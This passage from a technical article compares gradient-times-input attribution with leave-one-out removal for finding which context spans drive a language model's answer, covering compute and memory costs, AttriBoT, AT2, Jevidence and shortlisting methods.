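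The correlation can also be high even when there are large exceptions. Suppose eight of ten paragraphs have no effect. In the ninth, one sentence accounts for the paragraph's whole effect of 5. In the tenth, two sentences repeat the same fact, so their separate effects add up to 0.2, although deleting the paragraph has an effect of 1.5. The correlation between the summed sentence effects and the paragraph effects is still 0.97, because the ninth paragraph dominates it.

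The paragraphs in this test had only about four sentences on average. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one paragraph, so the sentences the model must combine are often in different paragraphs. The comparison does not measure interactions between those sentences. The result is therefore weaker evidence about long documents in which the relevant facts are spread over many sentences.

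Cohen-Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour in an example about the weather in Antarctica, where two sentences were mainly responsible for the response. Deleting both had about the same effect, in log-odds, as the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. When they used single words as spans on a different dataset, their linear model predicted the effects of removal less well. They suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. If so, adding up effects works better for sentences than for words, but this finding, too, is about removal and not gradient-times-input scores.

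### When should the two rankings agree?

The theory and the experiments suggest four conditions that should make agreement more likely. Only some have experimental support, and no study has directly tested any of them with summed gradient-times-input scores.

| Condition | Why it should help | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One span determines the answer | A large gap between the effects leaves room for errors in the scores | Measured in one small experiment, with a related slope |
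| The spans do not repeat one another | Repetition makes removal effects small and can flatten the slope | Measured for removal, inferred for gradients |
| The target function is not saturated | The slope at the actual input is closer to the average slope | Inferred from the mathematics |
| The spans have similar lengths | Errors that grow with length affect all spans about equally | Inferred from the arithmetic |

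In the small experiment, Liaw and colleagues hid the only relevant paragraph among eleven others, and the slope identified it. The haystack prompts also have one decisive message and no repetition, but gradient-times-input gave relevant tokens at most about two and a half times the average score of irrelevant ones. So a decisive span does not always score clearly higher than the rest of a long context.

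Many real questions have no single decisive span. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about an artist who worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. With Llama-3-8B, their method gave the four most important sentences scores of 1.82, 1.79, 1.71 and 1.46. A 2% error in either of the top two scores could swap their order. With Llama-3-70B, the four highest scores for the same question were 7.96, 5.17, 4.88 and 2.93, so it would take larger errors to change the order at the top.

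Retrieved documents often repeat the same facts. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before running leave-one-out or any method that approximates it. This makes the removal effects easier to interpret and should reduce the saturation that repeated evidence causes. Grouping duplicates into one span and removing them together would serve the same purpose.

Spans that are useful only in combination are less of a problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that infers that Alice is taller than Charlie from one text saying that Alice is taller than Bob and another saying that Bob is taller than Charlie. Deleting either text should have a large effect, and gradient-times-input also gives both texts high scores if their contributions roughly multiply.

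Saturation is more likely to change the ranking of spans when the response is long, because the model assigns higher probability to some of its tokens than to others. Scoring only the tokens of interest, such as a date, reduces this problem but does not remove saturation inside the model.

Knowledge from training can have the same effect as a duplicate in the context. Trinh and colleagues trained models further on a set of documents and compared how attribution methods ranked the same context before and after. Their similarity measure gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. In Llama 3 8B, the four methods scored between 0.36 and 0.43. None of the four was a gradient score, and all but one relied mainly on removing parts of the context.

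Gradient scores would probably change after such training too, so they could still agree with the new removal effects. But when the model already knows the answer, those effects may be so small that minor errors determine their ranking. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, a question about which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, the highest-scoring sentence changed the odds of the response by only about 4%, and the next by about 1%. Which sentence ranked higher therefore mattered little for the output, perhaps because the model already knew the answer or because the article repeated it.

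## When is the gradient score worth using instead of a removal experiment?

Gradient-times-input is most useful when there are many spans to score, only one response to explain, and full access to the model. For a few dozen sentences, it saves little or no compute over the faster removal methods researchers have developed, and those methods are better supported by evidence.

### Counting forward passes

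A gradient-times-input score needs about as much compute as two forward passes. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A backward pass in training takes about four, because it multiplies by each weight matrix to get the gradient for the layer's input and does a second multiplication to get the gradient for the weights. Gradient-times-input leaves the weights fixed, so it can skip the second multiplication, and its backward pass then takes about as much compute as the forward pass.

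Attention blocks are an exception because they multiply queries by keys and attention weights by value vectors, and all of these depend on the input. Backpropagation therefore needs two multiplications for each product, one for the gradient of each factor. This part of the computation is small for a context of a few thousand tokens, but it grows with the square of the context length.

For 50 sentences, exact removal takes 51 passes and the gradient score takes two. The true ratio is slightly lower, because the 50 removals each omit one sentence and so process as much text as 49 full passes, and the remaining pass isn't needed if the response's log-probability in the full context was saved when it was generated. The SQuAD 2.0 contexts that Liu and colleagues used averaged 50 sentences and 1,592 tokens. At that length, the gradient score for Llama 3.1 70B takes about $4.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations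 and exact removal takes about $1.1 \times 10^{16}$, or 25 times as many.

How much more compute removal takes than the gradient score depends almost entirely on the number of spans. Removing each of five retrieved documents in turn takes about four full passes, twice the compute of the gradient score. Removing each of the 1,592 tokens separately takes almost 800 times as much compute as the gradient score.

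### What the count leaves out

Measured times can be less favourable to the gradient score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports timings for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA questions. The paper's method, AT2, was more than twice as fast as a forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass, so the backward pass took roughly four times as long as the forward pass. Computing unneeded gradients for the weights could explain part of this gap. At that speed, the gradient score, which needs one forward and one backward pass, takes about as long as five forward passes.

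The count also applies only to a single target. If a reader wants separate scores for each of ten sentences in the response, the gradient method needs one forward pass and ten backward passes, or 11 in total. Removal needs no extra passes, because each run already gives the log-probability of every token in the response, which can be summed by sentence. The ratio of removal passes to gradient passes falls from about 25 to 4.5. If a backward pass takes four times as long as a forward pass, the gradient method takes as long as 41 forward passes, compared with 49 for removal.

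The gradient score also needs more memory than a removal experiment, which uses only forward passes. By a rough count, backpropagating through one layer of Llama 3.1 70B requires storing about 92,000 numbers per token, mostly from the feedforward block. Over 80 layers, at two bytes per number, that is 15 megabytes per token, or 23 gigabytes for 1,592 tokens. A forward pass needs to keep only the keys and values, which take about half a gigabyte. For 100,000 tokens, backpropagation needs about 1.5 terabytes and a forward pass about 33 gigabytes. Storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass reduces the 23 gigabytes to just over two, but adds about one forward pass of computation.

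Removal runs are independent, so an experimenter can spread them over several machines or process them in batches. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Running all 50 removals in one batch would take about 26 gigabytes of memory for keys and values, roughly as much as the backward pass, but smaller batches would need less.

Finally, a removal experiment does not require access to the model's weights. It needs only the log-probability of a fixed response, which a company could provide for a model it keeps private. A service that returns only newly generated text does not directly support either method.

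### Making removal cheaper

Liu and colleagues' *AttriBoT* combines four ways to reduce the cost of leave-one-out.

One way to speed up removal experiments is to reuse stored results. Removing the tenth of 50 sentences leaves the keys and values of the first nine unchanged, so the model only has to process the 40 sentences that follow. Averaged over all the sentences, this halves the arithmetic. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times.

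The second is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs with the largest effects. This relies on the finding that sentence effects nearly add up to paragraph effects. It can miss a paragraph in which one sentence supports the answer and another counts against it, because their effects cancel. The sentence tests also use a shortened context with only the selected paragraphs. If a discarded paragraph repeated a fact from a selected one, removing the remaining copy has a larger effect than it would in the full context.

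The third is to run the removals on a smaller model from the same family, using the large model's response as the fixed text. On HotpotQA, sentence effects in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those in the 1-billion-parameter model. These are Pearson correlations, so they mostly reflect the few sentences with large effects and depend little on the order of the rest. Small models from other families, such as Mistral 7B, were somewhat less accurate substitutes.

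The fourth is to use the small model only to discard unimportant spans, then run the removals for the remaining spans on the large model. The ten sentences with the highest scores in the 8B model included 85% of the sentences with unusually large effects in the 70B model.

The paper's formulas give the following amounts of compute for 50 sentences in ten equal paragraphs. These amounts exclude the question and the response, which are short.

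| Method | Cost in full forward passes of the 70B model | With stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | 49 | 24.5 |
| Paragraphs first, then the sentences of the top two | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| 8B model selects ten sentences, 70B model tests them | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Removal on the 8B model only | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Removal on the 1B model only | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Gradient-times-input on the 70B model | 2 | – |

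With stored keys and values, exact removal takes about $(N-1)/2$ passes for $N$ spans. If the gradient takes two passes, the two methods require equal compute at five spans. If it takes five, they do at 11 spans.

Together, the methods made attribution over 300 times faster than exact removal, and 30 times faster than generating the response. For 50 sentences, a 300-fold speed-up would cut the time to about a sixth of one forward pass, well below the time the gradient score takes. Liu and colleagues report some loss of accuracy at this speed. Agreement with the sentences people had marked as important fell by 10%, and agreement with the large model's own removal effects fell by more.

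A small model would make the gradient score cheaper too, but its errors would add to those of the slope.

### Estimating all the effects from random combinations

Liaw and colleagues take a different approach, which starts from the gradient and estimates the terms it leaves out. They give each span a weight $w_i$ that is 0 when the span is present and 1 when the attention blocks cannot see it. If $\phi(w)$ is the log-probability of the response, hiding span $i$ alone gives

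$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + T^{(1)}_i + T^{(2)}_{ii} + T^{(3)}_{iii} + \dots$$

where $e_i$ is the list of weights with a 1 for span $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $T^{(r)}$ is the table of Taylor coefficients of order $r$. One forward and one backward pass give the first two terms exactly. The later tables are too large to compute in full: with 50 spans, the third-order table has 125,000 entries. But only the 50 entries on its diagonal are needed.

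Multiplying a second-order table by random vectors of 1s and -1s can estimate its diagonal without computing the whole table. For example, if the table has rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, multiplying it by $(1, 1)$ gives $(4, -1)$. Multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(2, 3)$, and multiplying that result by $(1, -1)$ entry by entry gives $(2, -3)$. When $(4, -1)$ and $(2, -3)$ are averaged, the off-diagonal entries cancel, leaving the diagonal, $(3, -2)$.

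The actual method uses random complex numbers instead of the signs, which extends the idea to higher orders. It discards the smallest and largest estimates and averages the rest. For each span whose estimate is among the noisiest, it removes the span and measures the effect directly. Each evaluation carries several orders of derivatives through the forward and backward passes, so it takes more compute than an ordinary pass.

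The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability, which requires the Taylor coefficients to shrink quickly:

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

Here the left side is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\alpha(B)$ is a number that may depend on $B$ but not on $r$. If $\alpha(4)$ is finite, then with high probability every estimate is within $\varepsilon\,\alpha(4)$ of its true value. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can achieve this with substantially fewer evaluations.

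The factor $\alpha(4)$ matters in practice. If the vector of all the spans' slopes has length 5, then $\alpha(4)$ is at least 20. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 then requires an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, and the formula gives about 460 evaluations before multiplying by its constant factor.

The assumption can also fail for the spans that matter most. Suppose that a span receives a share $p$ of an attention head's weight, that its content is worth 1 to the output, and that all other content is worth 0. With the span partly hidden, the head's output is

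$$\frac{p(1-w)}{1-pw}$$

Hiding the span completely lowers this output by $p$, of which the term of order $r$ contributes $(1-p)p^r$. With $p = 0.9$, the slope accounts for only 0.09 of the 0.9 fall, and the first four orders together account for 0.31. Each term is $p$ times the previous one, but stability with $B = 4$ requires the terms to shrink at least as fast as powers of 1/4. In this example, a span with more than a quarter of a head's attention therefore breaks the stability assumption.

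Liaw and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with twelve paragraphs. They used the slope to find the paragraph with the answer, measured its effect exactly by removing it, and kept it in the prompt while estimating the effects of the others. The estimated size of the Taylor terms fell over the first four orders, but this check covered only the eleven irrelevant paragraphs. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

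Neither single removals nor the gradient score describes interactions between spans. *ProxySPEX*, by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and identifies the important interactions from the trees. Its predecessor, SPEX, needs tens of thousands of model runs. ProxySPEX needs a tenth as many, which is still far more than leave-one-out needs for a typical document.

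### Learning from earlier removals

The methods so far start afresh for each response. AT2 instead runs many removals once, uses them to fit one coefficient for each attention head, and applies the same coefficients to all later questions. If $a_h(A)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the tokens of span $A$, averaged over the response, the span's score is

$$\sum_h \theta_h \, a_h(A)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients $\theta_h$ on 2,000 training examples, hiding a random half of the tokens 32 times in each. They chose the coefficients whose summed scores best correlated with the changes in the response's log-odds. Coefficients fitted on a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those fitted on the task itself. AT2 was consistently more accurate than the l1 gradient norm and about as accurate as ContextCite, which needs new removals for every response.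 The comparison did not include gradient-times-input.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Exact removal for 50 sentences takes 49 passes per question, so AT2 saves compute after about 1,300 questions. A gradient score takes only two passes, so AT2 needs more than 32,000 questions to save compute over it. AT2 therefore suits a company that explains every answer its model gives, but not a researcher with a few hundred prompts. AT2 also learns from contexts with half the text missing, so it is not trained directly to predict the effect of removing one span.

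*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) trains on leave-one-out effects instead. It uses language models adapted to choose among fixed answers in one forward pass, without generating text. Its method also learns a coefficient for each attention head, but it uses attention from several positions at the end of the prompt, whereas the paper's adaptation of AT2 uses only the last position. Training required removing each of about 379,000 spans separately, across 44,747 questions, even though most of the documents were short. Once trained, the method adds 2% to 7% to the time of a decision, whereas leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long.

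The main test of *Jevidence* compared its rankings with evidence that people had marked, so these results do not establish that it predicts removal effects well. On one Gemma-based model, its top-ranked span was marked evidence for 90% of questions, compared with 78% for leave-one-out. The two methods were within five percentage points on questions where removing one marked span lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05. On the other questions, *Jevidence* led by 20 to 42 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gap to repeated evidence and to questions that the model can answer without the document. The learned score is therefore better at finding support for an answer, but only where its ranking differs from the removal ranking.

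### Shortlisting with the gradient

The gradient score can be used to choose which spans to remove. Liaw and colleagues used the gradient this way to pick one paragraph for exact removal. With 50 sentences, one could take the ten with the largest gradient-times-input scores and remove them one at a time from the full context. This takes about as much compute as 12 forward passes, or seven if the removals reuse stored keys and values. Ranking by absolute score is safer, because the sign of the score is unreliable in several tests.

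The second stage reorders the ten shortlisted sentences by removal effect, so errors in their gradient scores don't affect the final order. An irrelevant sentence with a high gradient score drops to the bottom because removing it has almost no effect.

If removal experiments cover only a shortlist of the spans with the highest gradient scores, they cannot find an important span that the scores missed. In the earlier example of a saturated span, the score was 0.06 although blanking out the span lowered the output by 1.99. If ten other spans score higher and fill the shortlist, the experiments will skip that span. A longer shortlist makes this less likely, but even perfect experiments on the shortlisted spans would not reveal the omission.

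A shortlist from a small model can also omit important sentences, but the omission rate is known for one dataset, where the 8B model's top ten missed 15% of the sentences with unusually large effects. Making the shortlist with the 8B model and then removing the ten sentences from the full context takes about eight passes with stored keys and values, nearly the same as the gradient shortlist. The small model is therefore the safer choice for sentences when one from the same family exists. For 1,592 separate tokens, making the shortlist alone would take about 91 passes with the 8B model and 11 with the 1B model, so the gradient takes much less compute.

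Removing a random sample of the spans outside the shortlist can show how often the gradient score misses an important one. Suppose a researcher runs the two-stage procedure on 400 questions with 50 sentences each. For each question, she also removes one sentence chosen at random from the 40 outside the shortlist. She counts a sentence as important if removing it at least halves the probability of the response. If six of the 400 sampled sentences are important, the estimated rate is 1.5%, or 0.6 missed sentences per question, with a standard error of about 0.24. If the shortlists contain an average of 1.8 important sentences, they include about 75% of the estimated 2.4 important sentences per question.

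Sampling adds less than one forward pass per question. The resulting estimate is an average over similar questions and does not identify the missed sentences. Sampling is much less informative about a single question. If removing ten of the 40 unlisted sentences reveals no important ones, up to nine of the other 30 could still be important, at 95% confidence.

For a single question, another check is to remove all 40 unlisted sentences together. If the log-probability of the response hardly changes, the shortlist is probably enough to produce the response. If the log-probability falls sharply and only one sentence was missed, testing half of the remaining candidates at a time would find that sentence in five or six more passes. This check can also reveal two unlisted sentences that repeat the same fact, which removing one sentence at a time would miss. But it removes most of the context, so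 part of any fall may come from the unfamiliar input.
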